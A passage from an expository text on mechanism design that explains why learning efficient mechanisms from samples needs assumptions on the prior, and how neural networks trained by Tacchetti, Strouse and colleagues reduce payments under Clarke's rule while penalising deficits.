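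A mediator with only a sample cannot tell the two markets apart until it sees the same triple twice. With a billion triples on the list and 1,000 observations, the chance of a repeat is about 0.05%. The mediator therefore cannot know whether efficient trade is possible. Even if it knew, it could not build the efficient mechanism without the rest of the list.

The second market is artificial, since one trader's value rarely reveals so much about another's. The proof shows that a learner needs some restriction on the prior. Independence is enough when there are one seller and two buyers with types between 0 and 1, because Babaioff and colleagues' algorithm then learns a nearly optimal deterministic mechanism from a polynomial number of samples. They have no comparable result for three buyers.

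### Neural networks

A neural network can represent pivot terms that depend on the other agents' reports without storing a number for every profile. In *A Neural Architecture for Designing Truthful and Efficient Auctions*, Tacchetti, Strouse and colleagues (2019) train networks to return as much of an auction's revenue as possible. One version computes the pivot term directly. The other starts from Clarke's rule and computes a refund that is never negative, so participation stays voluntary.

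| Method | Honesty | Participation | No deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full linear program on a grid | exact on the grid | exact on the grid | exact on the grid |
| Estimated constant charges | exact | on average, with high probability | on average, with high probability |
| Network computes the pivot term | exact | encouraged by a penalty | encouraged by a penalty |
| Network computes a refund | exact | exact | encouraged by a penalty |

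The penalty is 100 times the square of the deficit, so it is heavy for large deficits but light for small ones. If the network could set the payments in each auction separately, the best deficit would be 0.005, because reducing the payments slightly below zero lowers them by more than it raises the penalty.

Tacchetti and colleagues trained each network on 100,000 simulated auctions and tested it on 2,000 new ones. The networks that computed the pivot term cut payments by at least 60% compared with Clarke's rule and ran no deficits in the tests. Those that computed refunds returned even more, with almost no deficits. Simpler networks trained on the same data ran deficits more often, and some of those deficits were as large as half the revenue under Clarke's rule.

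Finding no deficits in 2,000 test auctions does not rule them out. The true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 700, and it could be higher if bidders' values were distributed differently from those in the training data.

Other networks learn the decisions and payments together, so they can search for mechanisms outside the Groves family. Osogami and colleagues point out that training these networks treats DSIC as a constraint to satisfy on the sample. Some agents may gain by lying unless the sample covers every possible type.
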